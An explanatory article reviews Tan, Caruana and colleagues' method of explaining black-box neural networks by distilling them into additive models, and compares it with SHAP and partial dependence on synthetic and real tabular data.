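# Rich Caruana and colleagues on explaining black-box models with distilled additive models

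## The method and the papers that set it out

A neural network trained on a table of data, such as hospital records or loan applications, can predict well without anyone being able to tell how it reaches its predictions. They depend on thousands of numerical weights that mean little individually. Researchers call such a system a black-box model. One way to explain it is to train a simpler model to imitate its outputs, then examine the simpler model. Sarah Tan, Giles Hooker, Paul Koch, Albert Gordo and Rich Caruana did this with an additive model, in a line of work that began in 2018. *Considerations when learning additive explanations for black-box models* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2023), published in the September issue of *Machine Learning*, is the last and fullest account of that work.

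Many popular explanation methods are local, meaning they explain one prediction at a time. SHAP, for instance, divides a prediction among the features (the columns of the table) using a rule from game theory, while LIME fits a small linear model around one case. Local explanations suit a loan applicant who wants the reason for one refusal, but they are less useful to a regulator, who may need to know whether the predicted risk ever rises with a feature when it should fall. To find out, the regulator would have to collect and combine a great many local explanations. The five authors wanted a global explanation, which describes the model's behaviour over all its inputs at once.

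An additive model predicts with a constant plus one separate function of each feature:

G(x) = h₀ + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + … + hₚ(xₚ)

The values of the p features in one case are x₁ to xₚ. Each function hᵢ can take any form, but it depends only on its own feature, so a reader can plot it. The plotted curve, called the feature shape, shows what that feature adds to the prediction at each of its values. In an invented example, a model of hourly bicycle rentals has a constant of 4, and its only features are hour of day and temperature. The hour curve is at +2 at 5 p.m., and the temperature curve is at −0.5 at five degrees. The prediction for 5 p.m. at five degrees is therefore 4 + 2 − 0.5 = 5.5, which a reader can check using the two plots.

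Such a model cannot represent an interaction, a part of the prediction that depends on two or more features jointly. If rentals peak at five o'clock on working days but not at weekends, the effect of the hour depends on the kind of day, and adding a curve for the hour to a separate value for the kind of day cannot reproduce it. Tan and colleagues note that even very shallow neural networks contain interactions. An additive explanation of a network is therefore an approximation, and its accuracy depends on the network and the data.

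In exchange, feature shapes give the reader more than the single numbers that other methods return. An importance score may rank the hour above the temperature without showing which hours raise demand. A SHAP value shows whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction, but only for one case. The value for temperature can differ between two cases with the same temperature because it also depends on the other features. So although the SHAP values for each case add up to the model's prediction, they do not form an additive model in the sense of the formula above. A drawback of feature shapes is that they require one plot per feature. The pneumonia data that Caruana and colleagues use has 46 features, and they concede that an explanation may become harder to read as the number of plots grows.

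### From the network to the curves

The procedure starts with the black-box model, called the teacher. In these experiments it is a standard feed-forward network trained on the true outcomes, or labels. Tan and colleagues tried several depths and chose two hidden layers of 512 units each for the main teacher. Networks with one hidden layer mostly underfitted, and those with three or four fitted the training data almost perfectly but did worse on new data, even under strong regularisation. The team kept a network with a single hidden layer of 8 units for comparison. With twelve inputs, the larger network has about 270,000 adjustable weights and the smaller one has 113.

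The researcher now sets the labels aside, runs each training example through the finished network, and records the output. For regression, the output is the predicted quantity. For classification, it is the logit, the logarithm of the predicted odds of the positive class. Logits suit a sum of curves because they can take any value, whereas a probability must stay between 0 and 1.

The student, an additive model, then learns to reproduce the recorded outputs. Its fitting procedure chooses the constant and all the curves so as to minimise the mean squared error

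(1/n) Σⱼ [ F(xʲ) − ( h₀ + Σᵢ hᵢ(xᵢʲ) ) ]²

where F(xʲ) is the teacher's output on the j-th of n training examples and xᵢʲ is the value of feature i in that example. An ordinary regression would have the true label where this formula has F(xʲ). That one substitution is what makes the procedure distillation. The curves end up as close to the teacher, on average over the training data, as a sum of single-feature functions of the chosen type can get. The last step is to plot each hᵢ.

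Tan and colleagues used the original labels again in one step, when they tuned the settings of their explanations to maximise accuracy against those labels on validation data. This probably matters little, because the curves themselves come from the teacher's outputs, but a researcher who cared only about describing the teacher would tune for agreement with the teacher instead.

The procedure doesn't require access to the network's weights or gradients, so random forests or boosted trees could serve as teachers equally well, though the experiments here use neural networks. The researcher also doesn't have to query the teacher repeatedly on altered inputs, as SHAP and partial dependence (the average prediction when one feature takes a given value in every data point) require. The bicycle-rental data has about 17,000 rows, of which 70% go into training, so distillation needs roughly 12,000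 predictions. Partial dependence over the same training rows, at fifty different temperatures, would need about 600,000 for the temperature curve alone. But the student learns only from the teacher's behaviour on the training examples, so its curves are a poor guide to what the teacher would do with inputs unlike them.

### Trees, splines and pairs

Caruana and colleagues built two additive students, which differ in how they represent each feature's curve. SAT, short for Student Bagged Additive Boosted Trees, uses many small decision trees. The algorithm starts from a constant prediction and computes its errors. It fits a small tree to those errors using only the first feature, adds a fraction of the tree's output to the prediction, recomputes the errors and moves on to the next feature. It cycles through all the features this way for many rounds. Since each tree uses one feature, the trees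 for that feature add up to a single curve made of small steps. Bagging means repeating the fit on random resamples of the data and averaging the results, which reduces noise.

SAS, or Student Additive Splines, represents each curve as a cubic spline, a chain of cubic polynomials joined so that the curve has no breaks or corners. Trees follow sudden jumps in the teacher's output better than splines do, but they produce more jagged curves where data points are few. Tan and colleagues found the two students about equally accurate on their data sets and conclude that the choice between them did not matter there. This is some evidence that the shapes are not an accident of the fitting software, but it is not evidence about interactions, because both students leave them out.

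An extension, SAT + pairs, adds functions of two features at a time, hᵢₖ(xᵢ, xₖ), to the sum. A reader can still inspect each of these terms, as a coloured grid instead of a curve. But the number of possible pairs grows quickly, from 66 with 12 features to 1,035 with 46, so a readable explanation can include only some of them. The extension does not include terms that involve three or more features.

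### Two ways to score an explanation

Because the explanation is itself a model, a researcher can measure its quality in two ways. Fidelity is how closely the student reproduces the teacher's outputs, and accuracy is how well the student predicts the true labels. For regression, Caruana and colleagues measure both by root mean squared error (RMSE), where lower is better. For classification, they measure accuracy by AUC, a score for how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, where higher is better.

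A student that closely copies a bad network has high fidelity but low accuracy, and it succeeds as an explanation of that network. A student can also be more accurate than the network it is supposed to describe. In one test on artificial data, the larger network had an error of 0.14 on the labels and its SAT student had an error of 0.12, so the student's predictions must have differed from the network's on some inputs.

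Fidelity seems to matter more than accuracy for explanation. Yet the main comparison of methods in the 2023 article uses only accuracy, following a suggestion by SHAP's inventors that an explanation can be treated as a model in its own right. The 2018 text tabulated both. Accuracy is a reasonable substitute for fidelity when the teacher is good and the student is much less accurate, because the gap then comes mostly from what the student failed to copy. It is a weak substitute when teacher and student score about the same, since two models can make equally many errors on different cases.

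### The earlier work behind it

Caruana had used one model to imitate another years earlier, for a different purpose. Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) wanted to shrink ensembles, large collections of models that predict jointly, so that they could run where storage or computing power was limited, such as in a hearing aid. Their method, which they called model compression, was to pass unlabelled data through the ensemble, collect its scores and train a small network on them. The small network could have a thousandth of the ensemble's parameters and often lost little or no accuracy.

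In 2014 Caruana and a co-author used the same technique to study the teacher. They trained shallow networks to mimic deep ones, and argued that if a shallow network of the same size can mimic a deep one closely, the function the deep network learned did not need depth. The work on additive explanations relies on a similar inference, that if a sum of curves reproduces a network closely, the network's function is nearly additive over the data and the curves describe it. Other researchers had distilled networks into decision trees to explain them as early as 1995, but Tan and colleagues state that nobody before them had tried additive models as the students.

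The additive models came from a separate series of papers. In 2012 Yin Lou, Caruana and Johannes Gehrke studied additive models with tree-based curves, and in 2013 they added pairwise terms, with Hooker as a fourth author. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues fitted such a model to hospital records of pneumonia patients, a data set also used in the tests of distillation. They could see from the model that it had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death, apparently because asthmatic patients had received more intensive care. In all of these papers the additive model learned from the labels and made the predictions itself, whereas in distillation the network still makes the predictions and the additive model is used only to describe it.

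Hooker contributed the mathematics of splitting a function into a constant, functions of single features, functions of pairs, and so on. In 2004 Hooker had published a method for discovering additive structure inside black-box functions. The decomposition precisely defines how much of a network an additive student can capture.

According to the article's contribution note, Tan designed, ran and analysed the experiments and wrote the paper. Hooker formulated the mathematics, Gordo ran experiments, and both worked on the text. Koch wrote software for the experiments, and Caruana analysed them. Koch and Caruana also helped develop InterpretML, the software package behind SAT.

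### From a method to a warning

The first of the work's four versions, "Transparent Model Distillation", appeared in January 2018. The authors tried to distil networks into tree-based additive models and ordinary boosted trees, and called their results "not yet conclusive". Tan, then a doctoral student, had promising results for networks of up to five layers on small classification data sets. It was still unclear whether the method would work for larger data sets and for regression.

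"Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation", a workshop paper out by December 2018, presented SAT and SAS. It tested them on artificial functions and five real data sets, and compared them with partial dependence and with global versions of SHAP and a gradient method. The authors gave firmer advice than before, recommending SHAP for explaining single predictions and distillation for global explanations.

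They rewrote the paper in October 2021, and the journal article followed in 2023. They kept much of the experimental material from 2018 but used it to support a different argument. Proposing distilled explanations is now one of three contributions, alongside a comparison of four additive methods within one mathematical framework and a study of how people use different kinds of explanation. In 2018 they told readers that they should use distillation for global explanations, but in the matching sentence of the article they write only that such methods "perform better".

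An experiment with altered labels illustrates the change. In 2018, Caruana and colleagues altered the labels for one range of humidity, a feature only loosely related to the others. The alteration showed up in the humidity curve, and they took this as validation. In the later text, they also altered the labels for a range of temperature, which has a near-duplicate feature in the data, and the alteration showed up in the curves of both features.

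Tan and colleagues begin by asking which additive explanation to trust when several look different, and they do not answer by recommending their own. When a model contains interactions or its features are correlated, no additive explanation is uniquely right, and each method has its own way of dividing shared effects among individual features.

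## How the methods divide up interactions and correlated features

An additive explanation has to leave interactions out, but the size of an interaction depends on how one writes the function down. Take the product x₁·x₂. For any two numbers a and b,

x₁·x₂ = (x₁ − a)(x₂ − b) + b·x₁ + a·x₂ − ab

If a and b are both 0, the product is all interaction and neither feature has a curve of its own. If b is 1, the curve for x₁ rises with slope 1, and if b is −1, it falls. All these versions give the same prediction for every input, so testing the model can't show which is right. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, including Hooker and Caruana, conclude in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2019) that a researcher must fix a rule for the split before interpreting any of the terms. Every method of drawing additive curves contains such a rule, though it is usually implicit.

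### Partial dependence, SHAP and gSHAP

In symbols, the partial dependence on feature i at the value z is

qᵢ(z) = (1/n) Σⱼ F(row j with xᵢ set to z)

Setting every temperature in the bicycle-rental data to 20 degrees creates some odd rows, such as warm January nights. A marginal plot avoids them by averaging F only over the rows in which the temperature was 20. But its curve for temperature also includes the effects of everything that accompanies warm weather, including the season.

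SHAP needs a prediction for a case in which only some features are known. Let S be a set of features, and let F_S be the average prediction when the features in S keep their values from the case and the other values come from the rest of the data. The Shapley value of feature i in that case is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] · [ F_{S with i} − F_S ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. This equals the average change in the prediction when feature i becomes known, over all the orders in which the p features could become known one at a time. gSHAP turns these values into a curve by averaging φᵢ over all rows that share the same value of feature i.

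Tan and colleagues also include a gradient method, which multiplies each feature's value by the slope of the network's output at that point. It can misdescribe even an additive function. For example, it returns 2x² for x².

They compare the methods against two reference points, the main effect and the total effect of each feature. Suppose F consists of single-feature terms eᵢ(xᵢ) and pair terms eᵢₖ(xᵢ, xₖ). The main effect of feature i uses only eᵢ. The total effect adds every pair term that contains feature i, and can be drawn as a curve by averaging over the other features. Total effects therefore count each pair term twice, once for each of its features. Both kinds of effect depend on how F is written, as the product above shows.

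### Where the methods agree, and where they part

If the features are statistically independent, there is a natural way to write F. One moves averages out of the joint terms and into the simpler ones until every joint term averages to zero over each of its own features:

F = f₀ + Σᵢ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ_S f_S(x_S)

Here S runs over all sets of two or more features. Statisticians call this the functional ANOVA or Hoeffding decomposition. For the product x₁·x₂, it sets a and b to the averages of x₁ and x₂.

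Partial dependence holds xᵢ fixed and averages over everything else. All the joint terms vanish, as do the curves of the other features, which leaves f₀ + fᵢ. For SHAP, Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, give a formula that divides every joint term equally among its features:

φᵢ = fᵢ + Σ f_S / |S|, summed over the joint terms that contain feature i

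When gSHAP averages this over all rows with the same xᵢ, the joint terms vanish again and fᵢ remains. The distilled student minimises the mean squared difference between F and a sum of curves. The joint terms are uncorrelated with any function of a single feature, so no choice of curves can reduce the error they cause, and the total error is smallest when the curves match each fᵢ. All three methods therefore estimate the same curves, and any differences between their results come from estimation.

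The argument fails when features are dependent, because a joint term that averages to zero over all rows may not average to zero over the rows where xᵢ has a particular value. Bénard (2025), in *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm*, explains that a unique decomposition still exists if each joint term has zero correlation with every function of only some of its features. Simple averaging no longer finds it. The single-feature terms of this decomposition are the distilled student's curves when there are only two features, but they can differ when there are three or more, because a joint term in x₁ and x₂ may still correlate with x₃.

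This example, which is not from the papers, can be checked by hand. Let F = x₁·x₂, where each feature is 0 or 1 and equals 1 with probability 0.2. If the features are independent, partial dependence, gSHAP and distillation all give each feature's curve a slope of 0.2 between 0 and 1. If the features instead have a correlation of 0.75, both are 0 in 76% of cases, both are 1 in 16%, and they differ in 8%.

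| Method | Slope | Prediction, both 0 | Prediction, one is 1 | Prediction, both 1 | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True F | – | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| Partial dependence | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.233 |
| gSHAP | 0.425 | −0.01 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.134 |
| Distilled | 0.457 | −0.02 | 0.43 | 0.89 | 0.132 |
| Marginal plot | 0.80 | −0.16 | 0.64 | 1.44 | 0.288 |

Partial dependence keeps its slope of 0.2 because it ignores the correlation. The distilled curves necessarily have the lowest error, though gSHAP's is only slightly higher. The distilled curves achieve this by fitting the common cases well and the rare ones badly. When exactly one feature is 1, the distilled model predicts 0.43, but the true value is 0. Any of these curves would mislead a reader who wants to know what happens when one feature changes alone, since the true change is either 0 or 1, depending on the other feature.

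The errors in the table assume that each curve is centred on its average over the data. Tan and colleagues instead centre partial dependence on the unweighted average over a feature's distinct values, so rare values count as much as common ones. In this example, their centring raises the error to 0.262 without changing the slope, so some of a partial dependence model's error may come from how it is centred.

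### Tests on functions with a known formula

To check that the curves describe the network and not merely the data, Tan and colleagues built an additive function of eight features:

F₁ = 3x₁ + x₂³ − π^(x₃) + exp(−2x₄²) + 1/(2 + |x₅|) + x₆·log|x₆| + √(2|x₇|) + max(0, x₇) + x₈⁴ + 2cos(πx₈)

Caruana and colleagues drew 50,000 cases with every feature independent and uniform between −1 and 1, added two noise features, and trained both networks on this data. An additive model trained directly on the data had an RMSE of 0.02 against the true values. The large network had 0.14 and its student 0.12. The small network and its student both had 0.46. Partial dependence did as well as the students, with 0.12 for the large network and 0.46 for the small one.

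The 0.02 error shows that an additive model can represent F₁ almost perfectly. If the students had recovered the pattern in the data, they would have scored about 0.02 as well, so their much larger errors must come from the networks. The fidelity scores in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) support this. The small network's student differed from that network by only 0.14, so it was far closer to the inaccurate network than to the truth.

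Those scores also suggest why the large network's student was more accurate than the network itself. The student differed from the network by 0.08, and 0.12² + 0.08² is about 0.14², as one would expect if the network had learned some interactions that F₁ does not contain and the student had dropped them. In that case, the student was a better model of the data but did not show a real fault in the network.

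In 2018 Tan and colleagues also used the curves to predict where the networks would fail, and the errors changed in the expected direction, though modestly. The large network's error rose from 0.14 to 0.17 at points where its curves departed from the true ones. The small network's error fell from 0.48 to 0.42 at points where its curves matched the true ones. (The 2018 text gives 0.48 for the small network's overall error, while the 2023 article gives 0.46.)

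A second function adds three interactions:

F₂ = F₁ + x₁·x₂ + |x₃|^(2|x₄|) + sec(x₃·x₅·x₆)

An additive explanation can absorb part of the middle term into the curve for x₄. With x₃ uniform between −1 and 1, the average of the term at a given x₄ is

½ ∫ |x₃|^(2|x₄|) dx₃ from −1 to 1 = ∫ t^(2|x₄|) dt from 0 to 1 = 1/(2|x₄| + 1)

This is a peak with a height of 1 at x₄ = 0 that falls to 1/3 at either end. Adding it to the bell shape exp(−2x₄²) that x₄ already had in F₁ makes the curve taller and more pointed. The networks' explanations had this shape.

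The product x₁·x₂ does not affect any curve, because its average at a given x₁ is x₁ times the average of x₂, which is zero. This depends on the range of the data; if x₂ had run from 0 to 1, the product would have added a slope of ½ to the curve for x₁. The product has a standard deviation of 1/3, so every additive approximation of F₂ must have an error of at least 0.33. The students' reported error in copying the network was 0.35 on F₂, against 0.07 to 0.08 on F₁. Most of the error on F₂ probably came from this one interaction, which a reader could not have detected from the plots.

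Partial dependence, gSHAP and the distilled student all gave similar curves for F₂. Partial dependence was the smoothest, and gSHAP came nearest to the total effects. Tan and colleagues say that the methods allocate the interactions slightly differently and that every allocation is valid. But the features in this test were independent, and the three methods estimate the same curves when features are independent. The small differences are therefore more likely to be estimation noise than different allocations. A version of F₂ with correlated features would have been a better test of the article's main claim, but Tan and colleagues do not report one.

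### Tests on altered real data

Correlation between features is relevant to the experiments in which the researchers altered labels in the bicycle-rental data and retrained the network after each change. In the humidity test, they added 1.0 to the label for rows with a humidity between 55 and 65, which produced the expected bump in the humidity curve. Humidity's highest correlation with another feature is 0.346, with wind speed. In the temperature test, they doubled the label for rows with a temperature between 15 and 18. The curve for "feeling temperature", a near-duplicate of temperature (correlation 0.988), also gained a bump.

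Tan and colleagues conclude that additive explanations spread effects across correlated features, so one cannot analyse those features separately. This seems like sound advice, but the experiment does not show whether the spreading happened in the network or in the student. The network received both temperatures as inputs, and nothing strongly favoured using one over the other. If it used both, the two bumps describe it faithfully, but if it used only one, the student introduced the second bump. Changing one temperature at a time in the network's input would have helped to distinguish these cases.

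Another experiment supported the method more clearly. Medical experts sometimes convert a continuous measurement into a few bands before a model is trained. Tan and colleagues trained a network on pneumonia data banded this way, then gave the student the network's outputs and the original continuous measurements, but not the bands. The student's curves for blood oxygen and respiration rate still had steps at the experts' cut-points.

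### How far the ambiguity goes

The 2023 article warns about both interactions and correlated features, but later theory supports the warning about interactions better. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that if a function is additive, SHAP values as defined above recover its curves exactly, however strongly the features depend on each other. They trained an additive model on a travel data set and found that its SHAP values lay almost exactly on its curve for the feature they plotted. Another version of SHAP, which fills in unknown features from cases that resemble the one at hand, has this property only when features are independent. Partial dependence also recovers the curves of an additive function, up to a constant. So a method that can query an additive function at any combination of inputs can recover its curves even when the features are correlated.

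A distilled student is less able to separate correlated features, since it learns only from the training rows. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) call this problem concurvity in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*. If a function of one feature nearly equals a combination of functions of the others throughout the data, a model can add it to one curve and subtract its equivalent from the rest with almost no change in predictions. In an artificial data set with seven features, they fitted additive models to two sets of three features that differed in only one feature. The errors were 0.528 and 0.539, compared with 0.521 for all seven. Temperature and feeling temperature are an extreme case of concurvity. Partial dependence and SHAP can separate the two, but only by running the network on hours at 5 degrees that feel like 30, where its training gives no reason to trust its output.

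Interactions can be divided up in a unique way, given a particular rule and a particular data distribution. Lengerich and colleagues call their procedure for this purification. It subtracts the weighted average of each row and column from a joint term's table of values, adds those averages to the single-feature curves, and repeats until every average is zero. The model's predictions stay the same, but the explanation can change a great deal. In a model of Californian house prices, the joint term for latitude and longitude had put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean, and purification removed this. In a model of deaths in intensive care, it substantially altered the curve for blood urea nitrogen. In models of COMPAS, a score of the risk of reoffending, the strength of the effects varied with the distribution used for the weights. The product example shows why, because the slope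 for x₁ is 0.2 if x₂ equals 1 in a fifth of cases and 0.5 if x₂ equals 1 in half of them. Plain SAT has no joint terms to purify, but the single-feature curves of SAT + pairs are best read after purification.

Disagreement between methods can also reveal interactions. In *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024) write partial dependence, SHAP and permutation importance (the effect of scrambling a feature) in terms of one decomposition. Partial dependence leaves out the joint terms, SHAP divides them equally among the features involved, and permutation importance counts them in full for each of those features. If the three disagree, the model must contain interactions. In a random forest trained on bicycle rentals, permutation importance ranked "working day" second and SHAP ranked it fourth, while partial dependence gave it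 no importance. This is the x₁·x₂ problem in real data, because working days raise demand at some hours and lower it at others. The comparison requires individual SHAP values, because gSHAP averages away much of the scatter that reveals the interaction, and with independent features its curve matches partial dependence even when the interactions are large.

Laberge and colleagues respond by splitting the data into regions where the model is closer to additive and explaining each region separately. On the bicycle data, every tree they grew split first on working day. Across six data sets, their regions reduced disagreement more than those of an ordinary decision tree. They acknowledge that readers must read several sets of plots, and that a curve may jump at the border between two regions when the model does not.

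Distillation can provide a similar check on SHAP. In *InstaSHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) argue that SHAP is generally trustworthy on a data set if an additive model can match the black-box model's accuracy or easily reproduce its predictions. On bicycle rentals, their additive model had a normalised squared error of 17.4%, compared with 6.6% for a neural network. Adding interactions to the additive model reduced its error to 6.2%, so neither SHAP values nor single-feature curves are enough for this data set.

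A researcher can also test a network for additivity without training a student. Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, takes two rows, swaps one feature's value between them, and compares the sum of the two predictions before and after. If the feature takes part in no interactions, the sum does not change. Adding a mild penalty for such changes during training on Californian house prices removed 91% of the measured interaction and raised the mean squared error by only 0.008, from 0.370. Most of the original network's interactions therefore contributed little to its accuracy. An additive student of that network would still have missed them, and its low fidelity would have accurately reflected the network's behaviour.

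## How faithful the explanations were on real data

Real data has no known formula to check curves against, so Tan and colleagues scored each explanation by its predictions. Two of their five data sets, Bikeshare (17,000 rows of bicycle-rental data, 12 features) and Loan (42,506 loans from an online lender, 22 features), are regression tasks. The other three, Magic (19,000 telescope readings, 10 features), Pneumonia (14,199 patients, 46 features) and FICO (9,861 credit records, 24 features), are classification tasks. For each data set, they trained the larger network, explained it with every method, and added up each explanation's curves to predict the labels of held-out rows.

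Accuracy against the true labels (2023):

| | Bikeshare (RMSE) | Loan (RMSE) | Magic (AUC) | Pneumonia (AUC) | FICO (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network itself | 0.38 | 1.91 | 94.06 | 82.18 | 79.37 |
| SAT | 0.98 | 2.35 | 90.75 | 82.24 | 79.42 |
| gSHAP | 1.02 | 5.10 | 88.98 | 82.31 | 79.36 |
| Partial dependence | 1.00 | 4.31 | 82.78 | 82.15 | 79.47 |
| Gradient method | 1.25 | 6.04 | 80.95 | 81.88 | 79.28 |
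| Decision tree | 0.60 | 2.66 | 91.44 | 79.38 | 78.19 |
| SAT + pairs | 0.60 | 2.13 | 90.75 | 82.23 | 79.44 |

AUC here is out of 100. The Bikeshare labels are apparently in hundreds of rentals per hour, so the network's typical error was about 38 rentals per hour and SAT's was about 98. The decision tree in the table was also trained by distillation.

### What accuracy leaves out

*Transparent Model Distillation* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) and the workshop paper later that year reported both fidelity and accuracy, but the 2023 comparison reported only accuracy. This is a problem because accuracy doesn't measure how well the student copied the network. On Pneumonia, for example, the student, SAT, has a slightly higher AUC than the network (82.24 against 82.18), but that doesn't show how closely their predictions match.

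The workshop paper's fidelity scores (RMSEs) for the small network make this concrete.

| Fidelity to the small network (2018) | Bikeshare | Loan | Magic | Pneumonia | FICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 0.64 | 1.15 | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| gSHAP | 0.68 | 1.28 | 1.29 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Gradient method | 0.71 | 1.54 | 35.40 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

The last three columns are in logits. An error of 0.21 would turn a predicted probability of 50% into about 55%, and an error of 1.12 would turn it into about 75%. On Pneumonia, SAT and gSHAP were equally accurate explanations of this network (AUCs of 82.01 and 82.02), but gSHAP's output was about a quarter further from the network's. The gradient method's 35.40 on Magic is more extreme. Tan and colleagues traced it to 16 gradients beyond ±1,000, whereas 99% of all gradients lay between −5.6 and 6. The method still had an AUC of 84.52, because AUC depends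 only on the ranking of cases, and a few extreme predictions hardly change the ranking.

For regression, accuracy limits how faithful the student can be. RMSE behaves like a distance, so the RMSE between the student's and the network's predictions must be at least the difference between their errors. On Bikeshare that difference is 0.98 − 0.38 = 0.60, which is already a serious failure to copy the network. But if the two errors are about equal, this minimum is close to zero and doesn't show whether the student is faithful.

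High fidelity doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted a linear model to the output of a network that predicted medical insurance costs. This linear copy accounted for 92% of the variance in the network's output but only 67% of the variance in the costs. The network accounted for 87% of the variance in the costs, and a linear model fitted directly to them accounted for 78%. The network seems to have had a large systematic bias, which the copy reproduced. If all the scores came from the same data, a linear correction would have removed 11 of the network's 13 points of error, which is the difference between the two linear models.

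### Bikeshare and FICO

An additive student does badly on Bikeshare mainly because hour and working day interact. On working days, rentals peak from 7 to 9 a.m. and from 5 to 7 p.m. At weekends those hours are quiet, and the peak runs from 10 a.m. to 4 p.m.

An example with invented numbers shows how an additive fit goes wrong here. Suppose demand at 8 a.m. is 5 on working days and 1 at weekends, while at 1 p.m. it is 2 on working days and 4 at weekends. With five working days for every two weekend days, the best additive fit predicts 4.1 on working days and 3.1 at weekends for 8 a.m., and 2.9 and 1.9 for 1 p.m. It predicts that weekend demand falls between morning and afternoon, when it rises from 1 to 4. The working-day predictions are only 0.9 out, because working days are more common and so count for more in the fit.

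Adding terms for pairs of features reduced the error on Bikeshare from 0.98 to 0.60, which closed about three quarters of the gap to the network in squared error. Some of the remaining gap may come from interactions among three features, since Tan and colleagues found that hour and working day also interact with temperature. On Loan, adding pairs closed about half the gap.

An average score also doesn't show where the copy fails. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) warns that a global surrogate, a simple model that stands in for a complex one, may smooth away distinct regimes in the data. It recommends reporting the share of test cases with an acceptable fit and flagging regions where the surrogate is unreliable. For Bikeshare, even separate fidelity scores for working days and weekends would have helped.

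On FICO, by contrast, the additive student's AUC was 79.42 against the network's 79.37, and adding pairs raised it by only 0.02. Even a sparse linear student, a weighted sum of a few features, reached 79.16, and many of the FICO curves are almost straight lines. The workshop paper's fidelity results also suggest that the student copied the network well, which accuracy alone wouldn't prove. FICO was the one data set on which the students copied the large network more closely than the small one, so their error on the large network must have been below the 0.21 logits in the table above.

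Decision trees can represent interactions, but they must approximate each smooth curve with a series of splits. They beat plain SAT on Bikeshare and Magic and lost to it on Loan, Pneumonia and FICO. On Pneumonia the tree (79.38) did worse than the sparse linear student (82.06), perhaps because it overfitted a small data set with many features. Tan and colleagues credit the tree's win on Magic to interactions, yet SAT + pairs has exactly the same score there as SAT. Either the important interactions on Magic involve three or more features, or the fitting procedure found no useful pairs.

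A tree of depth 6, with 64 leaves, only reached about 1.0 on Bikeshare. The tree that reached 0.60 must have been much larger, and few people could read it.

### A fair comparison with SHAP

gSHAP's poor scores on Bikeshare and Loan are not evidence against SHAP as a local method. When the researchers used the individual SHAP values for each row, without averaging them into curves, the RMSE was 0.37 on Bikeshare and 1.99 on Loan. The corresponding gSHAP scores were 1.02 and 5.10.

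The individual scores don't show that SHAP divides up predictions well, though. The SHAP values for a case add up to the network's prediction by definition, so they had to score about the same as the network (0.38 and 1.91). The small differences presumably come from approximations in computing the values. No one can use SHAP values to predict a new case without first running the network on it, either. A curve has to work for every case with the same feature value, which is a much harder test.

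The Loan score of 5.10 still needs explaining, because it is worse than the sparse linear student's 3.45. With the small network as teacher, gSHAP had scored 2.87, nearly as good as SAT's 2.82. The larger, more accurate network improved SAT to 2.35 but made gSHAP, partial dependence and the gradient method much worse. Tan and colleagues say partial dependence does poorly because its curves are too smooth. Another possibility is that correlated features matter more with the larger network. SHAP and partial dependence both run the network on artificial combinations of features, and a flexible network may give strange outputs there. Tan and colleagues don't test this in either version of the work.

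Tan and colleagues conclude that SHAP suits single predictions and distillation suits global curves. This seems right for anyone who wants curves that add up to something close to the network's output. But the design of the comparison favours distillation. SAT's training minimises squared distance from the network, and its tuning maximises accuracy on the labels, the quantity in the 2023 table. The other methods optimise neither. Tan and colleagues acknowledge the training advantage and call the result unsurprising.

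On Pneumonia, gSHAP had a higher AUC than the distilled student SAT, 82.31 against 82.24, so Caruana and colleagues are not quite right that the distilled students did as well as or better than the other methods in all cases. The difference is weak evidence about either explanation, because it is small and both scores are above the network's own.

Another kind of test compares an explanation with contributions known in advance. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) built models as sums of known terms, some of them joint terms of several features. They compared a joint term for two features with the sum of the explainer's contributions for those features. They tested five explainers, including SHAP, LIME and partial dependence, on 2,000 artificial models and on models trained on real data. SHAP did best, but every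 explainer got worse as the number of features and the number and size of interactions grew.

On the FICO data, SHAP's error in explaining an additive spline model was 0.003, compared with 0.795 for partial dependence and 0.949 for LIME. Error here is cosine distance, which is 0 when the contributions are in the right proportions. The figure for partial dependence may overstate how poorly it did, because the method recovers an additive function's curves only up to a constant, and constants affect cosine distance.

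Carmichael and Scheirer also checked whether the explainers that predicted best were the most faithful. The rank correlation was 0.8 for one FICO model and 0.2 for the other. These figures are rough because they compare only four explainers, but they are another reason to be careful about judging faithfulness by accuracy scores. The study did not include distilled students, so it does not show whether distillation would beat SHAP on a measure that neither method optimises.

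### A monotonicity check on credit scores

The organisers of the FICO contest encouraged entrants to make their models monotonic in 16 features, meaning that the prediction should only rise, or only fall, as the feature increases. The network had no such constraint, so Tan and colleagues used the curves to see what it had learned. Fifteen of the 16 curves went in the expected direction. The curve for "Months Since Most Recent Trade Open" (a trade is a credit account) should have fallen but rose, as did the curves from partial dependence, gSHAP and the gradient method.

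They then checked the network itself by setting this feature to a range of values in every row and recording the predictions. For 70% of the rows, the prediction rose as the feature increased. This confirms that the curve reflected a real property of the network rather than an error in the student model.

A curve describes the network's behaviour averaged over many cases, and here 30% of the rows did not follow it. Some rows might also depart from the curves for the 15 features that passed. A curve in the wrong direction gives a regulator good reason to query the network, but passing the check doesn't prove that the network treats every applicant as required.

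### Rudin's objection

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks people should not explain black boxes in high-stakes settings at all. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that "explanations must be wrong". If an explanation matched the original model completely, nobody would need the original. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and users can't trust it if they can't tell which cases those are. Anyone looking for errors also has to check two models instead of one.

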